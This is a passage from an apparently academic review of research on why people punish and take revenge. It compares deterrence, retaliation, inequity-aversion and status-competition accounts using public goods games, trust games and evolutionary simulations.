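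An offence can reveal how much the offender values the victim's welfare. Someone who breaks your window to rescue a child does as much damage as someone who breaks it for fun, but only the second person shows almost no concern for your interests. According to the theory, anger evolved to make such people give your welfare more weight, through the threat that you will otherwise harm them or stop cooperating. McCullough and colleagues add that revenge makes offenders more careful about how they treat you without making them care more about you. For example, people may be polite at work to a colleague they fear but insult that colleague behind their back.

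People who can do more harm, or do it at less risk, have more bargaining power, so they should get angry more easily. McCullough and colleagues report Sell and his co-authors' finding that stronger men were more prone to anger, had been in more fights, had won more of their conflicts and had more faith in aggression. Among women, attractiveness predicted similar attitudes but strength did not, perhaps because attractive women can more easily get others to take their side. These are only correlations, and strong men may simply have learned from experience that anger gets results.

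If the theory is right, anger is poorly suited to enforcing norms. A rule against theft protects both weak and strong people, but a strong man who gets angry more easily may demand better treatment than the rule gives him. His revenge would then be hard to distinguish from intimidation.

In his commentary on McCullough and colleagues, Sell distinguishes anger from hatred. Anger should fade once the offender shows a real change of attitude, and it has to be expressed openly, because the offender must know what to change. Hatred responds to a person whose existence is a threat, such as a rival, and its function is to weaken or remove them. An apology should do little to reduce hatred, and gossip or sabotage can serve its function as well as confrontation can. Researchers can test these predictions only if they can identify the emotion independently of them. Otherwise, they could explain away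 any avenger who ignored an apology by saying that the emotion must have been hatred.

An experiment by Rongjun Yu and colleagues, which Yu describes in another commentary, is harder to explain as bargaining. Two strangers did a task together, and a computer decided how much each of them won or lost. Participants could then pay 10 pence to change their partner's payoff by 50 pence. Some paid to take money from partners who had done better, although those partners had done nothing to show a lack of regard. Inequity aversion predicts this behaviour but the recalibrational theory does not, so at least some of the harm that people pay to inflict must have another cause.

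### People cooperate with those they have punished

The deterrence theory and the norm-enforcement theory make different predictions about whom people will punish. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, tested these predictions on 93 students in one experiment and 119 in another. They reasoned that if punishment evolved to uphold group norms, people should punish known cheats more heavily, no matter whom they had cheated, and then refuse to cooperate with them. If punishment evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment, people should punish those they intend to keep dealing with.

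Each student played with four partners, who were really a computer program. Before each game, students in the first experiment saw whether the partner had admitted being willing to cheat in four imaginary situations. Students in the second experiment instead saw how the partner had treated them in an earlier game and how the partner had treated someone else.

The game had two rounds. In the first experiment, a student could play safe and take $1.20 or trust the partner. If the partner honoured that trust, the student got $1.50. If the partner cheated, the student got 90 cents and the partner got $1.80, but the student could then spend 30 cents to take $1.20 from the partner. In the second round, they switched roles. The partner always trusted the student, who could share fairly or cheat.

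The students used the records to decide whom to trust. In the first experiment, they were less likely to trust partners who had admitted being willing to cheat in more of the situations. In the second, their trust depended on how the partner had treated them, but not on how the partner had treated someone else.

Partners' records of how they had treated others had no clear effect on whether the students punished them. The students punished 47 percent of the partners who cheated them in the first experiment and 64 percent in the second. The odds that they would share fairly in the second round were more than ten times as high if they had punished a cheat as if they had not. They were as likely to cooperate with a cheat they had punished as with a partner who had treated them well.

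Krasnow and colleagues conclude that people do not punish partners they have given up on. This fits the deterrence theory, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that students who wanted revenge could get it either by paying to punish the partner in the first round or by cheating the partner in the second, which was profitable. Those who had already punished therefore had no reason to take revenge again. Another is that students who cared about fairness tended both to punish cheats and to share when trusted. Because the students chose for themselves whether to punish, the experiment cannot easily separate these explanations.

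The weak effect of the records is a problem for both theories, though norm enforcers might reasonably punish the current offence and ignore the offender's history, as someone handing out parking fines usually does. Someone who has cheated you before is presumably more likely to do it again, so a system for deterring mistreatment should take past cheating into account. The students did not clearly do this, although the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

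### Why an unharmed bystander might feel threatened

People sometimes pay to punish a person who has mistreated a stranger. Deterrence could explain this if bystanders take the offence as a sign that the offender might mistreat them too. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea in two experiments.

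In the first experiment, 119 students played in anonymous groups of three. One player, the dictator, divided $10 with a recipient. A third player had $5 to spend on punishment, and each dollar removed a fifth of whatever the dictator had kept. The students said how much they would punish each possible division. If the dictator gave nothing, 55 percent were willing to spend at least a dollar.

The researchers also measured how much the dictators valued the other two players, the recipient and the bystander. Dictators made a series of choices, such as whether to keep $10 for themselves or give another player $20. Those who had given the recipient less also valued the bystander less (correlation 0.43), so the division was evidence of how much the dictator valued the bystander. Bystanders could earn money by guessing the dictators' choices, and they expected dictators to value the bystander and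 the recipient about equally. The less they thought a dictator valued them, the more they punished.

Bystanders' guesses about how much the dictator valued the recipient also predicted punishment. The two guesses were so similar that the experiment cannot show whether bystanders punished because they feared for themselves or because they resented how someone else was treated.

The second experiment, with 395 people online, was designed to separate these motives. A dictator divided a dollar with each of three people, giving each of them either 10 cents or 50. All three could punish the dictator. Those who knew only how the dictator had treated two others took both into account, and spent the most on punishment when both had received 10 cents. Among those who knew how the dictator had treated them and one other person, their own treatment explained about 19 percent of the variation in punishment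 and the other person's explained less than 3 percent. The smaller effect could have been due to chance.

These results count against the idea that people punish to uphold a norm of fair division regardless of who the victim is, because someone with that aim should also have punished dictators who treated them well and another person badly. But the results don't show that people punished to deter. A person who receives 10 cents while the dictator keeps 90 has been treated badly and also has less than the dictator, so either a wish to get even or inequity aversion would make them punish. The deterrence theory's most distinctive prediction is that unharmed bystanders punish because they fear being mistreated themselves, and the evidence for this is still the guesses in conditions where the two explanations overlap.

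### Minds formed in small groups

None of these people could expect to benefit from deterrence, because they played anonymously and would never knowingly deal with the same partner again. Evolutionary psychologists explain their behavior with the mismatch argument. They say that for most of human evolution, people lived in small groups and kept meeting the same individuals, so an offender could usually offend again. Because human minds evolved under those conditions, people may respond to an anonymous game as if they might meet the other players again. This may also be why drivers lose their temper with strangers they will never see again.

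Knowing the facts may not stop the response. Krasnow and colleagues give the example of men who are attracted to women they know to be using contraception, which nobody takes as evidence that sexual desire did not evolve for reproduction. McCullough and colleagues describe marmots in Colorado, which have not encountered wolves since the 1930s but still stop feeding and hide when they see a life-size picture of one.

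Retaliating even against a stranger can be worthwhile if there is some chance of meeting again. Suppose that revenge on a thief would save six goats if he stayed in the area and none if he left. If taking revenge means losing one goat, it is worthwhile as long as there is more than a one in six chance that he will stay. If it means losing four, the chance has to be more than two in three. Selection should therefore have made people quick to take revenge on strangers when they would lose little by it, but more careful when they would lose a lot. In the second of the 2012 experiments, punishing a cheat cost 5 cents.

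Critics object that this argument can excuse any loss, because defenders can count revenge that benefits the avenger as support for the theory and blame any other result on a system misfiring in a modern setting. For example, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* notes that in experiments, people who have been punished seldom become more cooperative towards the punisher. This seems to count against a theory of deterrence, but its defenders can reply that laboratory conditions differ from those in which our ancestors lived.

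The marmot case is stronger because biologists know when the wolves disappeared and that the marmots react differently to pictures of harmless animals. Nobody has a comparable record of how often our ancestors met people only once. McCullough and colleagues also admit that their opponents could use the argument just as well, by saying that altruistic punishment evolved in a world of repeated encounters and now misfires.

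Herbert Gintis, a leading defender of strong reciprocity, denies that our ancestors spent their lives with the same few companions. In his commentary he points out that people readily recognize when they can build a reputation and when they can't, and cooperate much more when they can. If that ability evolved, he argues, our ancestors must often have had important dealings that could not affect their reputation. Modern hunter-gatherers can sometimes act unseen, for instance by hiding a kill from the others. Gintis also cites climate, archaeological and genetic evidence that prehistoric people moved between groups and traded widely. He thinks people seek revenge when someone has wronged them morally, not just hurt them.

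His first point is a good answer to the claim that people cannot tell the difference, but it is less effective against the more modest claim that they notice the difference and do not fully adjust to it. A person could retaliate less against strangers than against neighbours and still retaliate more than is profitable. Strong reciprocity also predicts some punishment in one-shot games, so observing it there does not show which of the two theories is correct.

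A mismatch between evolved dispositions and modern life cannot explain revenge that ruins people in small communities where everyone knows everyone else. In his commentary, Michael Potegal gives the examples of the Waorani of Ecuador and the Gebusi of New Guinea, who were caught in cycles of revenge killing within their own societies. He thinks both may have been on their way to wiping themselves out before outsiders intervened. A disposition to take revenge can still be useful on average despite such results.

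### Does revenge need a system of its own?

Revenge may deter mistreatment without having its own mental machinery. Colin Holbrook, Daniel Fessler and Matthew Gervais argue in their commentary that anger can explain revenge when combined with abilities that people use for many other purposes. People need to predict what others will do, learn local customs and look after their reputations whether or not they are planning revenge. An audience makes people more generous as well as more violent, which suggests a general concern for reputation.

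Andrew Dellis and David Spurrett suggest that one system may deal with both favours and injuries by repaying each in kind. A person with such a system would not need a separate one for revenge.

Learning could also explain much of why people retaliate. Vladimir Konečni describes experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which people who had been insulted calmed down faster if they could give the offender what they believed were electric shocks. If hitting back stops the provocation and brings relief, people may learn to do it sooner. Konečni predicts that some avengers will eventually attack with little or no provocation. We would not expect this from a system that responds only to signs of mistreatment, so researchers could test the prediction by following the same pairs of people over time.

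Revenge is very widespread, but this does not settle whether people have a psychological mechanism that evolved specifically for it. In a 1992 study cited by McCullough and colleagues, Ericksen and Horton examined 186 societies. In 90 percent of them, people either avenged injuries to themselves or their relatives or had laws that replaced such revenge. For most of the rest, the records were missing or contradictory. Revenge also tends to be more common where people cannot rely on courts and police, as we would expect if it serves to deter mistreatment. But the philosopher and economist Don Ross argues that people in any society who depend on one another would be likely to discover strategies based on reciprocity. Revenge could therefore be widespread because it is useful and easy to invent.

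The claim that people retaliate to prevent future harm is the easiest part of the theory to test. Researchers could keep the injury the same and change only what the victim stands to gain from retaliating, for example by preventing the offender from doing further harm or ensuring that nobody else finds out. If victims retaliated just as much, the result would count against the theory, unless its defenders could show in advance which ancestral cue was still misleading the victims. The claim about strength can also be tested, but researchers would need to find out whether strong people are angrier because they are strong or because they have won more fights.

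It is much harder to test whether people have a dedicated mental system for revenge. Holbrook and colleagues concede that people would behave the same way whether they had one or several general systems working together. Dellis and Spurrett suggest looking for people with brain damage who can still return a favour but no longer retaliate, or the reverse. Ross wrote in his commentary that he knew of no clear reports of people who had lost only the capacity for revenge and forgiveness.

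## The view that punishment is competition for relative payoff and rank

Raihani and Bshary argue that people often punish in order to compete. If punishment hurts the target more than the punisher, the punisher is immediately better off relative to the target, even if nobody changes their behaviour. In the deterrence theory, revenge benefits the avenger only if somebody behaves better afterwards. Raihani and Bshary argue that competition explains some behaviour that deterrence does not, such as punishing in the last round of a game, sometimes more heavily than before, and punishing when the target will never find out.

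### How losing money can put someone ahead

Suppose Ben has 20 tokens, Carla has 26, and Ben can punish her at the usual fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3. If he spends 3 tokens, they both end with 17. If he spends 5, he ends with 15 and she with 11. He has lost 5 tokens but turned a deficit of 6 into a lead of 4, and he doesn't need Carla to do anything later to get that lead. At a ratio of 1:1, he would stay 6 tokens behind however much he spent.

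Raihani and Bshary point out that experimenters who use the 1:3 ratio build this opportunity for competition into the game. They know of no biological reason for the ratio. They also find it odd to give it to every player, because someone who can do a lot of harm while losing little is normally more powerful than the target, and two people can't each be more powerful than the other.

The calculation changes in larger groups. If a player in a group of n spends f tokens to take k × f from one other member, the player's payoff compared with the average of all the other members changes by

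k × f/(n − 1) − f.

This is positive only if k is greater than n − 1. At a ratio of 1:3, this holds for someone with a single partner, but in a group of four the gains and losses cancel out, as they did for Anna. In the earlier four-player example, a contributor who spends 12 tokens punishing the free rider ends with 12 tokens and the free rider with 8. But the other two contributors still have 24 each, so two players are now ahead of the punisher instead of one.

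Competition can therefore explain punishment in most public goods experiments only if people care more about beating the person they punish than about their position in the whole group.

### Local competition and spite

Whether it makes evolutionary sense to care so much about one rival depends on who else is competing. Suppose two birds have 10 units of food each and compete for one nest site, and each bird's chance of getting the site equals its share of their food. If one bird gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's, it has 9 units against 7, and its chance rises from 50 to 56 percent. If 1,000 such birds compete for 500 sites, the same attack lowers the attacker's chance from 50 to about 45 percent, because the attacker alone gives up food to do the harm, while the other 998 birds also benefit from it.

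Selection can therefore favour harming a rival when competition is local. Raihani and Bshary suggest that the human taste for punishment may have spread partly for this reason. Such punishment does not require that the target did anything wrong or that the punisher was a victim. Raihani and Bshary compare it with evictions among coral gobies, small fish that live in groups ranked by size. A female may evict a subordinate that grows too close to her size, which removes a competitor whether or not the evicted fish learns anything.

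Biologists follow W. D. Hamilton in calling an act spiteful if it lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the target. The bird that wins a nest site by destroying food doesn't fit this definition, though people might call it spiteful, because it will on average have more offspring than if it had done nothing. Selection can favour Hamiltonian spite if the harm helps the actor's relatives. Suppose an animal has one fewer offspring because it drives off a rival, and its full brother takes over the rival's territory and has three more offspring as a result. A full brother shares half of the animal's genes by descent, so biologists count his three extra offspring as equivalent to 1.5 of the animal's own, which is more than the one it lost.

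Experiments can test whether people harm others more when competition is fiercer or more local, but they cannot measure lifetime fitness. Raihani and Bshary cite some studies in which people do harm others more under these conditions.

### Dominance, prestige and generous people

People can also compete for rank, which brings benefits well beyond a single exchange. Someone has dominance if others give way out of fear, and prestige if others willingly respect and defer to them, for instance for their skill or generosity. In the dominance version of the competitive account, people harm their rivals to make those rivals, or others who hear about it, defer to them. This is a form of intimidation, and unlike closing a payoff gap, it works only if others change their behaviour.

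The dominance version could explain why people punish cooperators. Generosity can earn prestige, so a cooperator may rise above people who contribute less, and those people can respond by attacking. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) argue in *Homo homini lupus?* that antisocial punishment is aggression driven by competition for status. They point out that in ordinary life a reputation for cooperation attracts good partners. Nobody can earn such a reputation in an anonymous experiment, so they suspect that some people fall back on aggression, a more basic way to establish dominance.

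One example comes from societies where gifts create obligations. In ultimatum games there, a few people rejected offers of more than half the money. Someone who turns down 70 out of 100 loses 70 to take 30 from the proposer, and so gives up a lead of 40. Competition for relative payoff can't explain this, but competition for rank can if accepting a large gift puts the recipient in a subordinate position.

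Sylwester and colleagues also looked again at the 16 cities where Herrmann's team had measured antisocial punishment. They found more of it in poorer countries and in countries with greater inequality of power, where they think rank matters more to people's lives. In Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh, more than half of the participants punished both low and high contributors over the ten rounds. We would expect this if people were trying to get ahead of anyone they could, but they may also have punished low contributors on principle and high contributors out of revenge. Like the earlier comparisons between these cities, this one cannot show what causes the punishment.

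Better evidence comes from cases where people had nothing to avenge. Some players in the 16 cities punished cooperators in the first round, before anyone had punished them. In a Dutch experiment that Sylwester and colleagues describe, people who could destroy a partner's money without fear of retaliation did so in 40 percent of decisions. In Ukraine, the rate rose from about 11 percent to 25 percent when the partner could not tell what had caused the loss. Untraceable harm may still put people ahead of their partners, but it cannot make anyone afraid of them, so the Ukrainian result fits competition for payoff better than dominance. Sylwester and colleagues also suggest that some people may destroy money because the experiment gives them nothing else to do. In another study, punishment almost disappeared when players could pay to reward one another instead.

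People will also give up money to stay ahead without punishing anybody. In 1995 Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Hideki Nakamura ran a version of the public goods game in which each token contributed paid 1.43 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. Keeping a token cost a player 0.43 tokens and each other member 1.43. A self-interested player would have contributed everything, but many held some back. Saijo and Nakamura concluded that some people care more about their ranking than their earnings. Others may have misunderstood the game, since contributing is against a player's interest in the usual version and the difference is easy to miss.

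People who compete for relative payoff are probably a minority. Psychologists often ask people to choose between ways of dividing money with a stranger. According to figures that Sylwester and colleagues cite, 46 percent prefer equal shares, 38 percent take as much as they can, and 12 percent choose the division that puts them furthest ahead of the stranger.

### People who make others look bad

People competing for prestige have a particular reason to attack a generous person. Pleasant and Barclay (2018, *Why hate the good guy?*) reason that if people prefer cooperative partners, someone who wants to be chosen can either cooperate more or stop others from cooperating so much. In their experiment, people played a public goods game with punishment. Players who knew they were also competing to be chosen as a partner for a later trust game did more antisocial punishment (punishment of cooperators)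 than players who had no later game.

Neither differences in how much people contributed nor confusion about the rules explained this result. The Association for Psychological Science's article *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!”* says the researchers also checked for retaliation by low contributors whom others had punished. According to the University of Guelph's *People Love to Hate on Do-Gooders, Especially at Work* (2018), people punished cooperators even when this reduced the benefits to the whole group, including themselves.

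The experiment is good evidence that competition can cause antisocial punishment, because the researchers varied how much the players had to compete. It is less clear how the punishment was supposed to help the punishers. Pleasant and Barclay think that low contributors wanted to make high contributors give less, so that they would look better by comparison. But Sylwester and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which players could express disapproval without taking any money. Players used this option against low contributors but not against high ones, although they fined high contributors when they could. They seem to have wanted to reduce high contributors' earnings more than they wanted to make them less generous, though nobody was choosing partners in that experiment.

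Competition to be chosen also cannot explain most punishment of cooperators in the laboratory, because most experiments have no later stage where anyone chooses a partner. *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, an article in The Conversation, reports that about 20 percent of punishment across such studies is aimed at the most cooperative group members. People who resent a generous colleague at work might also resent a generous player in a game, even though looking bad there has no consequences. This is the mismatch argument again, and it is just as hard to test here.

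### When only rank pays

Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, paid 80 players fixed amounts based only on their final rank in the group, with much more for the winner. Players could see how much money the others had. The game had five rounds without punishment, then five with it. Contributions fell in the first five rounds and did not recover once players could punish.

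Players who had fallen behind punished more, most clearly in the last two rounds. But they did not consistently pick the richest targets, and richer players clearly received more punishment in only one round. How much people contributed had no detectable effect on how much they punished or how much others punished them.

People will evidently use punishment to compete if someone pays them to. This doesn't show that they value rank for its own sake, because a player who cared only about money would also have wanted to finish first in this experiment. Paál and Bereczkei found no sign that players punished more in the round after they lost money to punishment, but the players did not know who had punished them, so they had no good way to take revenge.

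### Theft in India and the United States

Competition is easier to separate from revenge in a game with a single thief. Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016), in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, recruited 2,400 people online, mostly from the United States and India, and paired them for a one-shot game. One player could steal 20 cents from the other, who could then pay 10 cents to take 30 cents from the first. The victim always lost the same amount, but the starting sums varied, so after the theft the thief could be poorer than the victim, equally well off, or richer.

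| | Punished by players in the United States | Punished by players in India |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves who did not end up richer than the victim | 11% | 19% |
| Thieves who ended up richer than the victim | 27% | 50% |

In both countries, people punished much more often when the theft left them with less than the thief. Americans rarely punished partners who had stolen nothing, but Indians punished them about as often as they punished thieves who did not end up with more than their victims. Bone and colleagues went back to an earlier experiment of the same kind and found that 16 percent of Indian players and 3 percent of American players had punished partners who did not steal.

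The potential punishers all started with at least as much money as their partners, so an Indian player who punished an honest partner was creating or extending a lead. Neither revenge nor inequity aversion can explain this, because the partner had done no harm and was not ahead. The game was played only once, so the punisher could not have hoped to influence the partner later. Bone and colleagues conclude that some of the Indian players were competing for status.

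Americans behaved less like competitors. They punished thieves more than honest partners even when the theft left the thief no richer than the victim, and so no more of a rival. They seem to have disliked both the theft itself and having less than their partner.

The contrast between the countries is less certain than the pattern within each. Only 176 of the potential punishers were in India, and they punished more in every situation, so their treatment of honest partners may be part of a general readiness to punish. India also had weaker civic norms than any country in the 16-city study, on the measure Herrmann's team used. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and people who do paid tasks online may not be typical of either.

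### Antisocial punishment in evolutionary models

Theorists have also asked whether a habit of punishing cooperators could survive over many generations. For years, most of their models excluded this possibility by allowing only cooperators to punish and only defectors to be punished. Rand and Nowak (2011) removed that restriction in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*.

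In their model, a computer repeatedly draws small groups from a population to play a public goods game. Cooperators contribute, defectors take a share without contributing, and "loners" stay out of the game for a small fixed payment. Strategies that earn more become more common. In one illustration, everyone earns 2 if all five members cooperate and 0 if all five defect, while a loner earns 1. Without punishment, the population cycles among the three strategies. Defectors exploit cooperators until few cooperators remain, loners then earn more than defectors, and once most people are loners, cooperators who meet each other earn more than loners.

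If cooperators can punish defectors, the cycle usually stops at cooperation. Averaged over 100,000 combinations of costs and benefits, the share of cooperators rises from 34 percent without punishment to 87 percent. But if every type can punish every other type, the share falls back to 34 percent, because defectors and loners can then also use punishment to protect themselves.

In the same illustration, imposing a fine of 1 costs 0.3. Suppose two cooperators are in a group with three loners who punish cooperators. Each cooperator earns 2 from the project but loses 3 in fines, and ends with −1. Each loner pays 0.6 to fine both cooperators and ends with 0.4. The loners have made themselves poorer, but they have stopped a more productive strategy from spreading. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment is mostly a self-interested way to hold off potential competitors.

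Rand and Nowak also looked for loners among real people by offering 196 online participants a choice between joining a public goods game and taking a fixed payment. Everyone then played a compulsory game with new partners and could punish them. Those who had taken the fixed payment punished the most generous contributors more than those who had chosen to join did. The model predicts this result, but people who avoid group projects may differ from others in many ways. Rand and Nowak call the evidence preliminary.

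In 2012 Julián García and Arne Traulsen found that the model's result depends on loners being able to punish. If they cannot, selection favours cooperation again. If Rand and Nowak's own model has no loners at all, defectors who punish cooperators are always the most common type, which does not describe students in Boston or Copenhagen.

The outcome can also change if people deal only with their neighbours. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) placed players on a large grid. Each player played with the four people next to them and sometimes copied a neighbour who was doing better. There were no loners. Cooperators and defectors could each punish the other side or leave punishing to others.

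When contributions produced a modest return, cooperators who punished always lost to defectors who punished. Adding defectors who did not punish let these cooperators survive. The non-punishing defectors benefited when others attacked cooperators but gave up none of their own payoff to do so. Near cooperators, they therefore earned more than the punishing defectors and gradually replaced them. Cooperators who punished could in turn defeat the non-punishing defectors. A small cluster of these cooperators, surrounded by a thin layer of non-punishing defectors, could therefore expand to fill the whole grid.

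The second-order free-rider problem usually hurts people who punish to uphold cooperation, but in this model it helps them, because defectors who punish have the same problem. It helps only for some fines and costs. In simulations where the fine was two or three times the cost of imposing it, cooperators who punished took over. When it was eight times the cost, non-punishing defectors saved too little to eliminate the defectors who punished, and the three types kept replacing one another. If punishing cost too much, cooperation died out. Szolnoki and Perc also stress that their result disappears when everyone mixes with everyone else.

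In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) let every possible strategy compete. They found that coordinated punishment of free riders could emerge, but antisocial punishment and opportunism limited how long it lasted.

The models make it plausible that antisocial punishment could evolve, but they don't specifically support the dominance version, because nobody in them defers to anyone. Sylwester and colleagues view that version more favourably. They argue from a model by Simon Powers, Daniel Taylor and Bryson that antisocial punishment could have evolved only alongside some other advantage, such as social dominance.

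### Revenge that does nothing for rank

Competition explains revenge less well than it explains attacks on people who have done no harm. Paál and Bereczkei note that people who retaliate target whoever punished them, who may not be the person whose loss would help them most. In the first example of a quarrel, the free rider had 29 tokens after the fine, the punisher had 19, and the other two contributors had 24 each. Spending 3 tokens to hit back at the punisher hurt the player already in last place and cut the free rider's lead over the other two from 5 tokens to 2, so someone who only wanted to stay in front would not have done it.

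Competition for payoff also cannot explain why cooperators in Falk and colleagues' experiment went on punishing defectors at a ratio of 1:1.

The competitive account does better if it claims to explain only antisocial punishment, which Raihani and Bshary describe as extremely rare at that ratio in several studies, including Falk and colleagues'. Sylwester and colleagues give less clear-cut figures for one of the same studies, by Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl. Antisocial punishment made up 28 percent of all acts of punishment at a ratio of 1:3, 18.5 and 22.3 percent in two versions where the fee equalled the fine, and 13 percent when punishers paid three times what their targets lost. Some people who punish cooperators therefore respond to whether punishing puts them ahead, but others punish even when it leaves them further behind.

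The dominance version can explain why people retaliate even when they give up a lot to do little harm. Raihani and Bshary suggest that someone who gives in to an attack by an equal may lose status, especially if others see it, so selection may have favoured people who retaliate. This idea is reasonable but hard to distinguish from the theory that revenge evolved to deter mistreatment, because in both the avenger benefits when others learn not to mistreat them.

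Laboratory experiments also provide little direct evidence that people defer to someone who punishes others. Most experiments hide who did the punishing, so nobody could defer to them. In a helping game that Raihani and Bshary describe, people punished unhelpful partners more when future partners would hear about it, and those future partners treated known punishers better. However, these punishers had penalised people for refusing to help, so their new partners may have been trying to avoid punishment for unhelpfulness in particular. When Jordan and colleagues tested whether people who had punished selfishness seemed dangerous, observers offered them barely more than they offered anyone else. In experiments with unequally powerful partners, defectors were no more likely to change their behaviour after a strong partner punished them than after a weak one did, although dominance should matter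 most when one side is stronger.

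## Do punishers want to deter, to get even or to level payoffs?

Someone who fines a thief may want to deter him, get even with him or stop him from ending up richer than his victim. After an ordinary theft, all three motives lead to the same act, because the victim can teach the thief a lesson, has lost money and has less than the thief. To tell the motives apart, experimenters have to remove one of these conditions and see whether people still pay to punish.

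The table shows whether a person with only one motive would punish in each of four such situations. Levelling means closing the gap with someone who has more. Competing means improving one's payoff relative to the target's, even when already ahead.

| Situation | To deter | To get even | To level | To compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target will never know about the punishment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
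| The victim still has more than the thief | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A computer caused the loss | No | No | Yes, if behind | Yes |
| The fee equals the fine (1:1) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

These predictions are about what people want, not why they evolved to want it. If people punish in secret, that is evidence against deterrence as their conscious aim, but not against the view that revenge evolved because it deters.

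### Punishment that the target never discovers

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) reports an experiment on secret punishment with 111 young men in Zurich. In each game, the punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money. The trustee then chose whether to return none, a quarter or half of it to one of them, while a computer chose what the other got back. The punisher could be a victim if the trustee decided the punisher's return, but was only an observer if the trustee decided the bystander's. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to take twice that amount from the trustee.

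In "open" games, the trustee got a message about any punishment. In "hidden" games, he lost the money without finding out. He couldn't work it out from his earnings, because he didn't know how much he had originally received. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this. In some games, the computer chose both returns, so the trustee was not to blame. Each punisher played 54 games with different people, and one of them counted for real money.

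Both victims and observers used hidden punishment, most of all against trustees who had returned nothing. The table shows how strongly the amount they spent depended on how much the trustee had returned. The figures are Cohen's d, a standardised measure on which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| | Hidden punishment | Open punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Observers | 0.47 | 0.70 |

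The figure for observers in hidden games fell just short of statistical significance, but these observers were clearly more likely to punish at all when the trustee had been unfair.

A wish to level payoffs cannot fully explain hidden punishment, because victims spent more on it when the trustee had chosen the return than when the computer had chosen the same return (d = 0.63). Observers made this distinction only when nothing was returned. Victims spent more than observers when the trustee had chosen, but the two groups spent similar amounts when the computer had. This fits Krasnow and colleagues' finding that people respond mainly to how someone has treated them personally.

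People also spent more on punishment when the trustee would find out about it. Observers did so whatever the trustee had returned (d = 0.66), but victims mainly when he had returned nothing. Crockett and colleagues suggest that these punishers wanted to communicate a norm, perhaps so that the trustee would behave better in future. The punishers could not gain from this, because they would not meet the trustee again, but his later partners could.

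However, an avenger may also want the target to know who is punishing him and why. *Belief-Based Motives Behind Punishment* (Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein, 2019) reports that people who are ready to punish severely will accept a milder punishment if it makes the target more aware of it. Crockett and colleagues recognise that open punishment may appeal to people because it hurts the target's feelings as well as reducing his earnings. Their experiment therefore shows that some people punish without any hope of deterring, but not how much of the extra spending in open games was for deterrence.

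There is also some evidence that people care about what punishment achieves. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* argues that if people punish purely for retribution, they should find it equally satisfying whatever effect it has on the transgressor. Earlier research on how people feel after punishing casts doubt on that prediction.

The Zurich punishers' stated motives did not match their behavior. On a five-point scale, they gave deterrence an average rating of 3.06 and retribution only 1.75. Those who rated deterrence higher spent more on open than on hidden punishment (correlation 0.42). But their ratings of retribution were unrelated to how much more they spent on hidden punishment when the trustee was to blame (correlation 0.02). The published significance levels imply that these correlations come from only about 45 of the 111 men, presumably those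 who punished, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

Perhaps people are reluctant to admit to an experimenter that they want revenge, or don't realise that they do. In York, a wish to hit back in chats between teammates predicted counter-punishment, which suggests that people can express the desire more freely in other settings.

### Paying when it cannot close the gap

Falk and colleagues changed the price of punishment to test whether people punish to level payoffs. In their experiment, 213 students in Zurich played a one-shot game in groups of three. Each player earned 36 tokens if all three cooperated and 20 if none did. If only one defected, the defector earned 44 and each cooperator 24, so the defection cost each cooperator 12 tokens.

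In one version, each token spent on punishment removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3.3 from a cooperator. In the other, each token spent removed only one token from either, so a player could not catch up with anyone by punishing.

| Who punished whom | Share who punished when the fine was larger than the fee | Share who punished at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
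| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punishing defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

Defectors behaved as if they wanted to increase their lead. But cooperators who punished took an average of 8.3 tokens from a defector when punishment was cheap and 8.0 when it was expensive, although this meant spending about two and a half times as much. They seem to have had a fairly definite idea of how much a defector should lose, and to have been willing to pay whatever it cost. Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation was the cooperators' most important motive.

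One objection is that a single cooperator's punishment at 1:1 can make the whole group somewhat more equal without helping that cooperator catch up with the defector. Suppose two cooperators have 24 tokens each and a defector has 44. If one cooperator spends 8 to take 8 from the defector, the three end up with 16, 24 and 36. The gap between punisher and defector is still 20, but the standard deviation of the group's payoffs falls from 9.4 tokens to 8.2. Someone who wanted everyone's payoffs to be closer together might therefore punish, but an inequity-averse player in the Fehr–Schmidt sense would not, because they would fall behind the other cooperator without gaining on the defector.

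The 1:1 ratio also does not separate retaliation from deterrence. The players learned how much the others had punished them, so a cooperator could have hoped to teach a defector a lesson for future dealings with other people. Crockett and colleagues' games with hidden punishment are better evidence for telling the two motives apart.

The players in both versions decided in advance how they would respond to each possible choice by the others. In a further session, 102 students responded to what the other players had actually done. Seventy percent of cooperators punished defectors, almost the same share as before, but they punished nearly twice as heavily. Deciding in advance may therefore make people's anger look weaker than it is, at least in experiments that measure how much they punish.

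### Thefts that leave the victim ahead

In a two-player game, nobody can punish to make a wider group more equal. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, paired 560 people online. One player started with 70 cents. The other started with 10, 30 or 70 cents and could steal 20 from the first. The victim could then pay 10 cents to take 30 from the thief. After the theft, a thief who had started with 10 cents was still poorer than the victim, one who had started with 30 had the same amount, and one who had started with 70 was richer.

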